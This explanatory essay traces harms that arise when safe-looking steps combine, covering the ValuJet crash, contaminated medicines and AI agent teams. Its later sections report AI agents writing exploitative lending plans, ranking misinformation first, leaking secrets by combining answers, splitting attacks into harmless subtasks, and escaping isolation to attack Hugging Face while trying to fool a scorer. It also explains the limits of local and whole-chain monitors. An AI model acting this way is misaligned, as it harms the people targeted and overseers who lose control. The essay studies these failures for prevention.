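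By July 1997, the FAA had 14 open investigations into generators shipped on commercial aircraft since the crash, despite all the publicity. This supports Langewiesche's pessimism, but weak enforcement could explain those shipments just as well as the industry's complexity could.

In *Operating Highly Complex and Hazardous Technological Systems Without Mistakes* (1998), the Canadian engineering professor Brian Stimpson objected to the idea that such accidents are inevitable. He pointed to aircraft carriers, where even the most junior sailor can halt flight operations over a safety concern without being punished for a false alarm. A similar culture might well have helped in SabreTech's hangar, where several people knew about the missing caps. It would have done less for the stock clerk, who thought the canisters were empty and so had no concern to raise without more information from the mechanics.

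### Who was held responsible?

The NTSB had found fault with three organisations, but the 1999 federal indictment charged only SabreTech and three of its employees. The 24 counts included conspiracy, false maintenance records, illegal transport of hazardous materials and placing destructive devices on an aircraft. One employee fled before the trial, and the other two were not convicted. The jury cleared the company of conspiracy, false records, sabotage and wilfully breaking the transport rules, but convicted it on eight counts of recklessly causing the transport of hazardous materials and one of wilfully failing to train its staff.

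In August 2000, the trial court fined SabreTech $2 million and ordered it to pay $9,060,400 in restitution. EHS Today's *Jet Repair Company Sentenced for Role in Plane Crash* (2000) described SabreTech as the first American aviation company convicted of crimes related to a commercial jet crash.

The appeals court overturned most of that outcome. Judge Dubina (2001), in *United States of America versus SabreTech, Inc*, explained that Congress had made it a crime to recklessly break hazardous-materials regulations issued under the main aviation statute. The regulations in this case came from a separate statute, which punished only wilful violations. The court therefore threw out all eight recklessness convictions, and the restitution order along with them, without deciding whether SabreTech had been reckless.

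The court upheld SabreTech's conviction for failing to train its staff. The company had a manual on handling hazardous materials, so the jury could infer that it knew its staff needed instruction, and several employees testified that they had received none. The court sent the case back for a new sentence on that count alone. That crime was a failure by the company as a whole and did not depend on blaming any one person.

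Langewiesche records that SabreTech fired the two mechanics who had signed the cards and closed its Miami operation in January 1997. The FAA grounded ValuJet about five weeks after the crash, and the airline resumed flights later that year. The FAA's chief regulator also lost his job.

Within two weeks of the crash, the government banned oxygen generators from passenger aircraft but exempted empty ones, according to EBSCO's *ValuJet Flight 592 crash*. A ramp agent who relied on SabreTech's ticket to apply that ban would still have let the boxes through, because the ticket listed the generators as empty. In December 1996, regulators issued a final rule prohibiting the transport of oxygen generators on passenger aircraft.

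Changing the cargo holds took longer. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997), the agency had asked for smoke detectors and extinguishers in 1988, after a fire aboard an American Airlines flight carrying an undeclared chemical. The FAA refused in 1993 because it judged that the equipment would not be worth the cost. After the ValuJet crash, the FAA reversed its position. It proposed requiring the equipment in June 1997 and issued the final rule in 1998, with a deadline of March 2001. An extinguisher might not have put out a fire this intense, but the NTSB thought that early warning and a slower fire would probably have given the pilots time to land. Unlike a ban on certain cargo, this protection works even when the cargo is mislabeled.

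## How do contaminated medicines pass the checks at every stage?

A medicine usually passes through several companies before it reaches a patient. One firm makes the active ingredient, another turns it into tablets or syrup, and traders may handle it in between. Each delivery normally comes with a certificate of analysis, a sheet of test results that later firms rely on much as ValuJet's ramp agents relied on the shipping ticket. The tests follow a specification, which lists the properties and impurities to test for.

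A contaminated batch can get through if the contaminant isn't on the list of substances to test for, if nobody runs the tests, or if the tests can't tell the contaminant from the medicine. Valsartan, a blood-pressure drug that companies recalled in 2018, contained an impurity that wasn't on anyone's list. Makers of poisonous syrups have repeatedly skipped the tests. In 2007 and 2008, companies ran the standard tests on the blood thinner heparin, but the tests could not detect the adulterant.

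### Valsartan and the impurity on nobody's list

Zhejiang Huahai Pharmaceutical, a Chinese company, made valsartan's active ingredient for drug companies in Europe and the United States. In November 2011, it approved a new manufacturing process that used a different solvent, hoping to improve the process, increase yield and lower costs. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) described the change in a warning letter, *Zhejiang Huahai Pharmaceutical MARCS-CMS 566685* (2018).

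The new process also produced NDMA, a probable human carcinogen. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) explained the likely cause in its *Assessment report* (2019). The solvent can release a small amount of another compound, which can react with a chemical the factory added later to destroy a toxic reagent left over from an earlier reaction. In this process, neither the solvent nor the clean-up chemical would have produced NDMA without the other.

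No later check covered NDMA. Huahai tested for the impurities it expected, and the tablet makers bought an ingredient that met its specification. Regulators' chemists reviewed manufacturing processes on paper, and inspectors could read the factory's test records. But as Gottlieb and Woodcock (2018) explained in *Statement from FDA Commissioner Scott Gottlieb, M.D., and Janet Woodcock, M.D*, companies test for the impurities they think might form, so the records can't reveal one that nobody has thought of. The FDA issued internationally agreed guidance on impurities of this kind in March 2018, but a company could apply it only after recognising that a particular impurity might occur.

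NDMA was discovered through a test meant to detect leftover solvents. On 6 June 2018, a customer complained to Huahai about an unknown peak in the test's graph, which shows a peak for each substance. Edney (2022), in *‘Please pay attention’*, reports that Novartis, which developed valsartan, detected NDMA in Huahai's ingredient during routine testing that month. Prinston, an American tablet maker, alerted the FDA on 19 June, and recalls began in July. By the end of August, companies were recalling more than half of the valsartan products on the US market. In Germany, the recall affected around 40% of valsartan patients, according to *Hypertension trials update*.

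Nobody knows how many people the impurity harmed. The FDA estimated that if 8,000 people took the highest dose every day for four years, there might be one extra case of cancer among them, or 12.5 per 100,000. The EMA's worst case was 22 per 100,000, but it assumed six years of exposure, which accounts for about two-thirds of the difference. Woodcock stressed that the vast majority of patients had taken in much less NDMA than the FDA's estimate assumed (Brennan, 2019, *FDA Clarifies Impurity Risks From ARB Recalls*).

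Patient data can't yet settle whether contaminated valsartan causes cancer. *Risk assessment of N-nitrosamines in food* describes a Danish study by Pottegård and colleagues that followed 5,150 valsartan users, of whom 302 developed cancer. The rate was 9% higher with contaminated products, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 15% lower to 41% higher. Half the patients were followed for less than 4.6 years, which is short for cancer. The study was also far too small, because even if the EMA's worst case had applied to every patient, it would have caused only about one extra cancer over all their lifetimes.

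The same uncertainty makes it hard to prove that valsartan caused any one person's illness. In the first American test case, the court excluded the plaintiff's only expert on whether the drug had caused a patient's liver cancer, and ruled for the defendants, as Alexander (2025) recounts in *Unreliable Specific Causation Opinions Take Down Valsartan Bellwether*.

### Could Huahai have known?

The FDA gave two answers on whether the contamination could have been foreseen. In August 2018, Gottlieb and Woodcock wrote that neither regulators nor the industry had fully understood how NDMA could form in this process. In its warning letter that November, the FDA blamed Huahai for failing to assess the change properly. Huahai had argued that predicting NDMA required "an extra dimension over current industry practice". The FDA replied that common practice doesn't always meet the legal standard. In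 *US FDA Warning Letter Hits Huahai For Failure To Prevent Valsartan Contamination*, the trade publication Citeline pointed out that this conflicted with the agency's earlier statement. But in 2022, an FDA spokeswoman told Edney that nobody would have expected manufacturers to test for NDMA at the time.

These positions are compatible if a duty to test for NDMA is separate from a duty to find out what a new process makes. Hardly anyone expected manufacturers to test for NDMA, but the second duty applies to any drug manufacturer that changes its process, and the evidence against Huahai is stronger there. Graphs from batches made in 2012 to validate the new process showed at least one unidentified peak in the area where investigators later suspected that NDMA would appear. Huahai told FDA investigators that it had dismissed such a peak as noise. In another episode, two batches of partly finished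 valsartan exceeded the limit for an unknown impurity. The company had planned to identify the impurity but never did, and it reprocessed the batches and released them for further production, which was an ordinary fault whatever the impurity was.

In an internal email in July 2017, Huahai scientist Jinsheng Lin warned his supervisor and other managers that a new process he was working on for a related drug, irbesartan, created a very toxic impurity. He wrote that the impurity was similar to NDMA, which he said occurred in valsartan. He also pointed to another company's 2013 patent, which discussed an alternative to the clean-up chemical.

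Lawyers for the patients call the email a smoking gun. Huahai's lawyer answered that the company couldn't have known from the email alone that a carcinogen would form in its valsartan, and that the translation from Chinese was difficult. On a plain reading, the email shows that at least one scientist had made the connection almost a year before the recall. But he did so more than five years after Huahai approved the process, so the email is mainly evidence about what the company did from 2017 onwards.

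Other manufacturers also missed the contamination, which counts in Huahai's favour. By the end of January 2019, European authorities had suspended seven certificates for valsartan ingredients, held by companies in China, India and Mexico. The FDA found much higher levels of NDMA at Huahai than elsewhere, but if the problem had been obvious, so many companies would probably not have missed it.

The contamination also had causes other than the 2011 decision. According to the EMA's *Update on review of valsartan medicines*, valsartan from Huahai's previous process contained a related impurity, NDEA. The FDA found NDMA even in batches from a process that didn't use the new solvent. Solvent recycling may explain this, because recycled solvents can carry impurities from one production line to another. Companies don't declare solvent recovery as part of their manufacturing process, so authorities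 don't generally assess the risk, and a reviewer who understood every declared step could still have missed this route.

### What changed after valsartan

The EU first focused on valsartan and closely related drugs. In April 2019, it gave the companies licensed to sell them two years to review their processes and test for nitrosamines, the chemical family that includes NDMA and NDEA. That September, it asked for a similar review of all medicines made by chemical synthesis, and later added biological medicines. Companies had to assess the risk on paper, test any product at risk, and fix any problems they found. Sufficiently sensitive tests were hard to develop, so regulators extended the final deadlines to 2023, according to the EMA's *Nitrosamine impurities in human medicines* (2025).

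In November 2020, the EU also moved the nitrosamine limits for these drugs from the active ingredient to the finished product. The change matters because impurities can also form late in the chain. *The EU Response to the Presence of Nitrosamine Impurities in Medicines* (Ruepp, Frötschl and colleagues, 2021) describes impurities that formed while companies were making or packaging the final product. Investigators think that traces left in the active ingredient of metformin, a diabetes drug, may have reacted with traces in its inactive ingredients or packaging. If so, metformin is an even clearer composition hazard than valsartan, because the reacting substances could come from different suppliers who had each met their own specifications.

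Regulators found that responsibility for such risks was often unclear. When the EMA asked about candesartan, another drug in the group, many licence holders forwarded material from their suppliers without adding their own risk assessment. European regulators therefore aimed to clarify each company's role in a lessons-learned exercise completed in 2020, according to the EMA's *European regulators make recommendations drawing on lessons learnt from presence of nitrosamines*. They also wanted ingredient makers to collect information on how they had developed their processes and report it at inspections, according to Citeline's *The EU's Top Valsartan Lesson*. The regulators said that by April 2025 they had addressed most of the recommendations.

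The development records could help with impurities that nobody has thought of yet. Most of the other measures target nitrosamines, so a different kind of impurity could be missed in the same way.

### Syrups and the copied certificate

Syrup makers use glycerine and similar liquids as a base. Since the 1930s, toxic industrial solvents have repeatedly replaced these liquids in medicines, causing kidney failure and death. In a joint 2025 report, the World Health Organization (WHO) and the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime counted about 1,300 deaths in 25 incidents over 90 years.

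Walt Bogdanich and Jake Hooker reported the best-documented case in *From China to Panama, a Trail of Poisoned Medicine* (The New York Times, 2007). A Chinese factory that had no approval to make medicinal ingredients sold a solvent as almost pure glycerine. The barrels passed through an exporter in Beijing, a trader in Barcelona and an importer in Panama, none of which tested the contents. Companies along the way removed the names of the manufacturer and previous owners from the certificate, so later buyers could not tell who had made the product or where the test results came from. A government laboratory in Panama then mixed the liquid into about 260,000 bottles of cold medicine.

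In September 2006, a Panamanian doctor reported that an unusual number of patients had developed unexplained kidney failure, often with neurological symptoms. Of the first 21 patients, 12 died. Rentz and colleagues (2008) compared 42 patients with the illness to 140 other hospital patients and found a very strong association with a prescription cough syrup. Laboratory tests then confirmed the solvent in the patients, the syrup and the supposed glycerine. By May 2007, officials had confirmed 100 deaths, and families had reported 365.

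Much the same thing happened again on a larger scale. In October 2022, the WHO warned about four Indian-made syrups found in The Gambia, where about 70 children died. By January 2023, it had linked contaminated syrups to more than 300 deaths in The Gambia, Indonesia and Uzbekistan, mostly of children under five.

Indonesia had the most deaths, about 200. Prosecutors there said that the manufacturer, Afi Farma, had relied on its supplier's certificates instead of testing the ingredient. The company's lawyer replied that the national regulator did not require rigorous testing of ingredients. In November 2023, a court convicted the chief executive and three other officials. Police also accused a supplier further up the chain of putting false labels on the drums. If the prosecutors and police are both right, a supplier lied about the ingredient, and Afi Farma failed to detect this because it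 negligently did not test what it received.

In June 2023, after the deaths abroad, India began requiring cough syrup exporters to have their products tested at an approved laboratory. The rule did not cover syrup sold within India. In September and October 2025, more than 20 children died in central India after taking Coldrif, a cough syrup made by a small company in southern India. The state where the company was based tested the syrup and found a toxic solvent far above the permitted limit. India's national regulator then reported that inspections had found manufacturers using ingredients without testing every batch.

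The contaminated syrups are not, strictly speaking, composition hazards. The poison was in the drum from the start, as the suspected peanut was in the British mustard, and a suitable test on arrival would have found it. The supply chain mainly added false reassurance. By the time the barrels reached the Panamanian laboratory, several companies had vouched that they held glycerine, but all of them were relying on one factory's claim, and copying its certificate added no evidence.

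After the deaths in Panama, the FDA advised drug makers in 2007 to test every container of glycerine for the solvent before use, whatever the supplier's certificate stated. It extended the advice to other vulnerable ingredients in 2023. Companies therefore had a practical remedy long before 2022, and the later deaths reflect uneven testing by companies and uneven enforcement by regulators.

### Heparin and the test that could not see

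Heparin stops blood from clotting during dialysis and surgery, and manufacturers extract it from pig intestines. The supply chain for Baxter, an American company, began in small Chinese workshops that produced crude heparin. Dealers combined the workshops' output and sold it to a plant in Changzhou. The plant purified it for Scientific Protein Laboratories, an American firm that supplied Baxter. According to the companies, someone added a cheaper substance before the heparin reached the Changzhou plant.

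The purifiers and Baxter ran the tests that the official drug standards required, and the contaminated heparin passed because those tests mainly measured how the drug behaved and could not distinguish the adulterant from heparin. The FDA had approved the Changzhou plant as a supplier without inspecting it, because staff had confused it with another plant with a similar name. China's drug regulator had not inspected it either, because the plant was not registered as a drug manufacturer.

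The problem came to light when a children's hospital in Missouri noticed sudden reactions among dialysis patients and alerted health authorities in January 2008. Blossom and colleagues (2008) then identified 152 reactions in 113 patients across 13 American states, typically with low blood pressure, nausea or shortness of breath soon after the heparin injection. The reactions were strongly linked to Baxter's heparin. Of 54 reactions for which they knew the exact batch, 52 involved a contaminated batch.

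The FDA received reports of 81 deaths from January 2007 to early 2008 among heparin patients who had shown signs of an allergic reaction or low blood pressure. It could not establish how many the adulterant had caused, because many of the patients were already seriously ill. Baxter recalled its products, and in March 2008 scientists identified the adulterant with more discriminating methods. Regulators eventually found contaminated heparin in 11 countries.

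That June, the organisation that sets American drug standards added tests that could detect the adulterant, and tightened them in 2009. FDA officials suspected deliberate fraud, because the substance was much cheaper than heparin and a pig disease in China had pushed up heparin prices. Nobody has publicly identified the person responsible.

This chain had a dishonest step, as the Panamanian one did, but the later companies tested the product rather than just copying a certificate. Their tests all missed the same contaminant, and in that respect heparin resembles valsartan more than the syrups. The later companies still bore some blame. When FDA inspectors finally visited the Changzhou plant in February 2008, they found that it had not properly vetted some of its suppliers.

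### How visible were the hazards at the time?

The cases differ in how much of the chain met the standards of the time and in who could realistically have noticed the danger.

| Case | What went wrong first | Later steps that met the standards of the day | Who could have noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valsartan | Huahai assessed a process change too narrowly | Tablet makers' routine tests and most official reviews | Huahai's chemists, or anyone who investigated the unknown peak |
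| Syrups | Someone sold a toxic solvent as a safe ingredient, or a manufacturer bought an unsuitable one | Few, because manufacturers could have tested the ingredient | Any trader or manufacturer who tested the contents |
| Heparin | Someone added a cheaper substance | The required tests at the purifiers and at Baxter | The person who added it, or a laboratory using finer methods |

Only the valsartan case required someone to combine facts that were harmless separately. Huahai was in the best position to do so, because it knew its own solvents, reactions and recycling practices. The tablet makers saw a finished ingredient, and regulators saw the process that Huahai had declared. The most dangerous combination arose inside a single factory, and the contaminated ingredient then spread around the world through the handoffs. The chemistry of the valsartan case is close to a pure composition hazard,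 but Huahai's handling of the unknown impurities makes it a mixed case.

Hindsight probably makes this chain look more visible than it was. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed that people who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was. The peak in Huahai's graphs looks like an obvious warning to someone who knows that it was probably NDMA. Judging the chemists fairly would require knowing how many similar peaks they saw and how many of those were harmless, but the FDA's letter includes neither number. The basic chemistry can also look more obvious in hindsight. The EMA cites a 1967 paper for one route to the related impurity NDEA, but that knowledge was useful only to someone who thought of applying it to this process.

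The syrup contamination was much easier to foresee than the heparin contamination. A medicine containing one of the same solvents killed more than 100 Americans in 1937, so manufacturers in 2006 and 2025 had ample warning. Heparin buyers had reason to worry about fraud in general because prices were rising, but they couldn't tell from the prices which substance to look for.

In 2017, before the FDA knew that Huahai's valsartan contained NDMA, its inspectors criticised the company for failing to investigate unidentified impurities adequately. They made this criticism without hindsight, so it shows that the company's approach fell short by the standards of the time. But according to the agency's *Q&A on angiotensin II receptor blocker (ARB) medication class investigation*, the inspectors were looking at tests that would not normally have detected nitrosamines. Huahai could therefore have followed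 up every one of those results and still have missed the NDMA.

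## Does this happen in teams of AI agents?

The firms that passed on contaminated medicines mostly saw only their own part of the chain, and AI agents that split a task can be in the same position. Most of the evidence about such agents comes from simulations. The most detailed study without an attacker, *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), compared teams of AI agents with a single agent doing the same job. The teams did more for the client's business, but their work was less ethical. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, and they mainly tested the company's model Claude Opus 4.1.

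### A consultancy and a software team

Ten of the 12 tasks went to a simulated consultancy. In each, a client wanted a business plan for a situation that resembled a real case a US federal agency had pursued. One client, a bank that wanted to earn more from consumer lending, said its most profitable customers were often poorer households and members of certain minority communities, who refinanced their loans and paid late fees. In a similar case, the lender Countrywide had paid $335 million to settle allegations of discrimination.

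The consultancy's managers, specialists and interns were all AI agents. They worked by email, and one of them, the communication director, wrote the final proposal. The single agent received the same request and a list of roles, and was told to simulate a discussion among those roles before writing its proposal.

The other two tasks went to a software team. A project manager agent divided the work among coding agents, which shared their files but communicated only when one asked another to approve its work. One task was to build a news recommender that attracted as many views as possible while avoiding misinformation. The other was to build a system for deciding which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The system had to keep costs down without missing cases, and treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. Shen and colleagues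 designed both tasks so that no solution could fully meet both goals.

The researchers ran each consultancy task 15 times and each software task 50 times. Seven AI models from different developers graded the consultancy's proposals from 1 to 7 for business value and for ethics. The ethics scale came from Claude's constitution, the principles that Anthropic trains the model to follow. The software tasks didn't need graders, because the researchers could run the finished programs on new data and count the false articles or missed sepsis cases.

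In the consultancy, the single agents scored 2.92 points higher on ethics, on a scale with a six-point range. Refusals explain part of the gap. Single agents more often declined the request or proposed something else, which earned them high marks for ethics and low marks for business. When the researchers excluded refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points.

The bank's request produced one of the sharpest differences between the single agent and the team. *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, the researchers' summary, converts the scores to a scale from 0 to 1. The single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics. In the summary's example, the single agent refused to target vulnerable borrowers and suggested financial health programmes instead. The team proposed seeking out customers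 in low-income areas and encouraging them to refinance, and added a plan for limiting scrutiny from regulators.

AI graders can share a bias, so the researchers also asked people to rate 74 of the proposals without knowing which system had written them. The raters judged what each proposal would do if a company followed it, regardless of how carefully it was worded. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the single agents an average of 0.72 and the teams 0.38, while the AI graders gave the same proposals 0.85 and 0.42. Only one person rated each proposal, and none was recruited as an ethicist, but the gap is large enough that bias in the AI graders is unlikely to explain it.

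### Agents that saw only their own part

Shen and colleagues read the transcripts to find out why the teams did worse. The explanation closest to a composition hazard is what they call compartmentalisation, where agents do their own parts without seeing an ethical problem that others have encountered. In the lending task, some agents prepared financial projections or researched the market, unaware that other agents had raised concerns. Projecting the revenue from a group of customers is ordinary work that becomes dangerous only as part of a plan to exploit them. The single agent, which saw the whole request, almost always discussed the ethics.

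The software teams also tended to lose requirements that the manager did not write into a subtask, and these usually included ethics. In the news task, 30 of the 50 single agents combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as filters for sensational headlines, while 37 of the 50 teams relied on a language model alone.

In one news run, an agent wrote documentation stating that the system would minimise misinformation, but another agent wrote ranking code that gave each article a misinformation score and put the highest scores at the top. Neither agent could see the other's work. Of the 50 articles that the finished system recommended, 44 were misinformation. A single agent on the same task included a penalty for misinformation in its formula, and its system recommended ten misinformation articles.

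The limit on misinformation also changed, from at most 5% of recommendations in the original request to a target of 20% in the team's documentation. The single agent's documentation kept the 5% figure, although the agent's system missed it by a wide margin.

Whether this run was a composition hazard depends on what the coding agent had been told. Its code put the articles with the most misinformation first, which would suit a moderator reviewing suspicious articles. If its instructions asked only for articles ranked by misinformation, the code met them, and the hazard arose when the system used that ranking for recommendations. But the code was in the recommendation script, so a competent inspector looking at that file alone might well have rejected it.

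The consultancy's proposals raise a similar doubt. Compartmentalisation can explain why the agents working on projections raised no concerns, but the communication director wrote the whole proposal and could have seen what it would lead to. Shen and colleagues scored only the finished work and did not test whether each agent's contribution met its own safety requirement. Their results therefore show that a team can behave worse than its members would alone, but not that every step was safe.

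### Objections that went nowhere

In other runs, an agent noticed the problem, but it made no difference. Some consultancy agents emailed their ethical concerns to colleagues, who ignored them and then left them out of later emails. ValuJet's representative in Miami described a similar experience with the mechanics. In one software run, an agent asked a colleague to approve an evaluation script that favoured misinformation. The colleague had written a more balanced algorithm but approved the script without mentioning the conflict. Reviewing agents generally ran the existing tests and approved the work if it passed.

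Agents were also too accommodating towards one another. When one proposed an unethical strategy, others often added caveats instead of rejecting it, and the final proposal contained both. Shen and colleagues suspect that training agents to be helpful makes them treat another agent's idea as a request to fulfil.

These failures don't arise purely from combining safe steps, because an agent that reads a warning and carries on, or recognises a harmful plan and only softens the wording, has made a mistake that a check on that agent could catch. They also need a different remedy. An agent that sees only its own part of the task needs more information, while one that ignores a warning needs a reason to act on information it already has.

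The transcripts don't show how much each cause contributed to the 2.92-point gap. A follow-up study, *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), attributes much of the difference between teams and single agents to diffusion of responsibility, in which agents respect each other's areas and nobody looks after the safety of the whole. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification for the whole system with an agent responsible for enforcing it. That result fits a mixture of causes, because the specification supplies missing information and the enforcing agent has the authority to act on an objection.

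### Different models and different teams

Shen and colleagues repeated the experiments with Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model that Anthropic had specifically tested for safety as an agent. The table shows how much single agents outscored teams on ethics, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy (ten scenarios) | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| News recommender | 0.14 | 0.14 |
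| Sepsis treatment | 0.15 | 0.01 |

The newer model almost closed the gap between single agents and teams in the consultancy and the sepsis task, mainly because its teams behaved better. In the news task, single agents and teams both improved by about 0.21, so the gap stayed the same. Better training of individual agents can therefore fix much of the problem, but not reliably all of it. The news task produced the clearest case of agents working in ignorance of each other, but the sepsis teams also divided their work, and their gap nearly vanished. So these results don't show that training cures excessive helpfulness but not compartmentalisation.

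Results for other models were mixed. Claude Sonnet 4 showed gaps much like those of Opus 4.1. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 showed no general gap, but its single agents already scored poorly on ethics, which left less room for teams to do worse. GPT-5-Mini agents often failed to send emails in the right format, so their teams were frequently worse for business than a single agent.

The team's structure had little effect on ethics, and much less than the model did. The researchers generated 90 consultancies with 3 to 16 agents, some hierarchical, some flat and some arranged around a central agent. They deliberately added agents with instructions to ignore ethics to some teams, and the share of these agents mattered more than the structure. A company could therefore reorganize its agents and still have the same problem.

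### Harmless answers that reveal a secret

Privacy provides a cleaner example of composition, because researchers can ensure that no agent holds the secret. Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, gave each of several AI agents a different table of harmless facts. One table might match customer numbers to names, another to purchases, and a third might list insurance claims. Someone who combines the agents' answers can work out that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test and is probably worried about his heart. No single agent's table is enough to infer this, just as no single share is enough to reveal the secret in Clarkson and Schneider's example.

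Patil and colleagues used 119 invented scenarios that paired sensitive questions with harmless ones. Both kinds required combining several agents' answers. An AI questioner put its queries to the agents one at a time, and the agents could answer or refuse. They ran on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro or OpenAI's GPT-5. A good defence would protect the sensitive facts while still letting the questioner learn the harmless ones.

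The first number in each table cell is the percentage of sensitive cases in which the questioner failed to learn the secret. The second is the percentage of harmless cases in which the questioner got the correct answer.

| What each agent did | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoned from its own table only | 31 / 69 | 34 / 66 | 71 / 64 |
| Also used a list of sensitive combinations and its own past queries | 30 / 64 | 39 / 74 | 92 / 64 |
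| Also estimated what the questioner already knew | 89 / 57 | 97 / 53 | 94 / 62 |
| Shared its query history with the other agents, any of which could block an answer | 87 / 70 | 90 / 70 | 88 / 66 |

Qwen and Gemini did worse than the first row suggests. The questioner learned the sensitive facts exactly as often as the harmless ones, so these agents were not distinguishing between the two. The 31% and 34% probably reflect cases in which the questioner made a mistake or failed to get an answer.

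When agents estimated what the questioner knew, they protected far more secrets but also refused many harmless questions. Patil and colleagues conclude that sharing histories gives the best balance, but if the two percentages count equally, their figures support this only for Gemini. With Qwen, an agent that voted several times on its own did very slightly better. With GPT-5, an agent needed only the list and its own past queries. A stronger model may be able to recognise a dangerous combination from partial information, at least when told which combinations to look for.

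These rates are closer to a worst case than to a forecast. The questioner was an adversary, and the researchers gave it a correct plan for which facts to collect, so it did not have to discover that the combination was possible. But a leak like this could also happen without bad intent, if an office assistant joined the same tables while compiling a report from several departments and printed the result. The experiment did not test this.

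### Deliberate division and the Hugging Face incident

People can also exploit this weakness on purpose. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2025) found in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that combinations of AI models sometimes completed harmful tasks about ten times as often as the individual models did. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, hackers used innocent-looking subtasks to target around 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic uncovers first large-scale AI-orchestrated cyberattack*.

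The largest publicly known incident involving a group of AI agents was of a different kind. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks and were trying to learn how to fool the automated scorer.

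The agents coordinated by asking each other for help, assigning work and waiting for one another's signals, and they reached results that probably none could have achieved alone. But their steps were not safe individually, because each agent was already breaking the rules. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents realised the attack was unethical and outside their task but joined anyway, partly because they were generally inclined to help their peers. One agent described the plan in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized", according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). A monitor reading that agent's reasoning alone would have had good grounds to stop it.

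The part of the incident most like the curry kitchen involved people. In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the leaders handling it did not know about the board or understand why the messages mattered. The company fixed the security problems it had found, rebuilt the affected service and resumed its tests. The rebuild happened to erase the message board, but the agents created another within days. Restarting the tests was reasonable for people who thought they had fixed an ordinary security problem, but another team had information showing that it was dangerous.

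### How strong is the evidence?

None of the experiments has all the features of the curry case. A third experiment, *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, checked the parts individually, which Shen and colleagues did not do, but it tested separate updates to one agent instead of a team.

| Experiment | Several agents? | No attacker? | Parts safe on their own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Not tested |
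| Patil and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes, by design |
| *Harness Evolution* | No | Yes | Yes, tested |

Together, these studies make it very likely that accidental composition hazards can occur in teams of AI agents. They can't show how often this happens in ordinary use, because Shen and colleagues deliberately designed tasks that set profit against ethics, and Patil and colleagues built a secret into every sensitive scenario. A company whose agents sort invoices will probably face such conflicts less often.

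Few cases from real deployments have been documented. Anderson reviews three prominent incidents involving several agents, and none is an accidental composition hazard. Two are the espionage campaign and the Hugging Face attack, and the third is another safety test, in which agents coordinated in ways the testers had not allowed. The way companies use agents may partly explain the shortage, since Reid and colleagues found few deliberately connected agents outside programming. Poor records could also hide cases. The Decoder reported that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has asked AI companies to log incidents of agent misbehaviour systematically and investigate the most serious ones.

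Developers also rarely test whole groups of agents before release. In August 2026, Anderson found only two examples in system cards, the reports developers publish about a new model's abilities and risks. One was a set of basic tests of what groups of Claude Opus 5 agents could do, and the other was a simulated business competition between agents. Researchers have begun to build broader methods. *HARP* (2026) examines the full record of a team's work, but it first compromises one part, such as an agent or a shared memory, then measures how far the harm spreads. This is useful for studying attacks and spreading errors, but it would not reveal a hazard in a team whose parts all work as intended.

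An accidental case would be hard to recognise even in good records. Shen and colleagues could count the 44 false articles because fact-checkers had already labelled the dataset. A company without those labels would have seen documentation with a promise to minimise misinformation, and a recommender that drew 4.1 million views, compared with 2.7 million for the single agent's safer version.

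## Do monitors that see the whole chain catch what local checks miss?

A whole-chain monitor checks several or all steps together, before, during or after the work. In tests, these monitors usually catch more hazards than local checks do, but how much more depends on whether they have the facts that make a combination dangerous. Most of the tests involve deliberate misuse, so they are weaker evidence about accidents like the mislabelled curry.

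### The limit on a local check

In the curry kitchen, the label matches the recipe record whichever spice blend is in the pot. A cleverer inspector who saw only those two documents would do no better than the existing check, because the documents look the same for dangerous and harmless batches. Stopping every label would catch all the dangerous batches but also all the harmless ones, and stopping a random 5% would catch 5% of each.

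Hu and Wang (2026), in *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm*, prove the general rule. A check's detection rate is the share of hazardous cases it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. The rule is:

detection rate − false-positive rate ≤ d

Here d is the total variation distance between the check's observations in hazardous cases and its observations in harmless ones. This is the most that the probability of any set of possible observations can differ between the two kinds of case. It is 0 if the cases look exactly alike and 1 if they never look alike. The observations that trigger the alarm are one such set, so the difference between the two rates can't be larger than d.

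Suppose the kitchen stamps the labels of rush orders, and cooks use substitutes more often when rushed. The stamp appears on 15% of the labels for dangerous batches and 5% of the others, and the labels are otherwise alike, so the distance is 0.1. A check that flags every stamped label catches 15% of the dangerous batches with 5% false positives, and no check with this view can catch more at that false-positive rate. If the inspector also saw the spice's data sheet, the distance would rise to almost 1, because mustard listed on the data sheet but missing from the label is a clear sign of danger.

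*The Oversight Gap* (2026) uses the same distance to separate failures that no monitor with the same view could have avoided from a particular monitor's own mistakes. It scores monitors by the average of the share of harmful cases blocked and the share of harmless cases approved. The best possible score is 50% plus half the distance, or 55% with the stamped labels. If a monitor scored 52%, better training could add at most three points, and any further improvement would require giving it a different view.

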